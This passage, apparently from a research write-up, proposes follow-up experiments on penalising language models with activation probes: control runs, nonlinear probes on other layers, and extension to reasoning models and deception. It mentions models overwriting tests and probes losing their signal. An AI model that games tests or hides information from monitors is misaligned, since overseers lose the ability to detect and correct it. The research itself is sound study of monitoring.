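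Each combination also needs a control run with no probe in training, because the toxicity study suggests that ordinary training can damage a probe too. After training, researchers should run a fixed set of texts through both the old and the new model and score them with the original probe, to separate drift in the model's activations from changes in what the policy writes. They should then fit new probes, including nonlinear ones and ones on other layers. A linear probe alone can make information appear almost gone when it is still present. Fel and colleagues give an example from an image model, where a new linear probe detected the background of a picture with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe at the same layer exceeded 0.98.

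Researchers should continue the runs well past the point where behaviour first improves and repeat them on larger models that reason in writing. Qwen3-4B answered without writing out its reasoning, so its results don't show whether a penalty on activations also changes what a model writes in its chain of thought. Extending the experiments to deception would be hardest, because researchers have no independent measure of it comparable to a count of overwritten tests.
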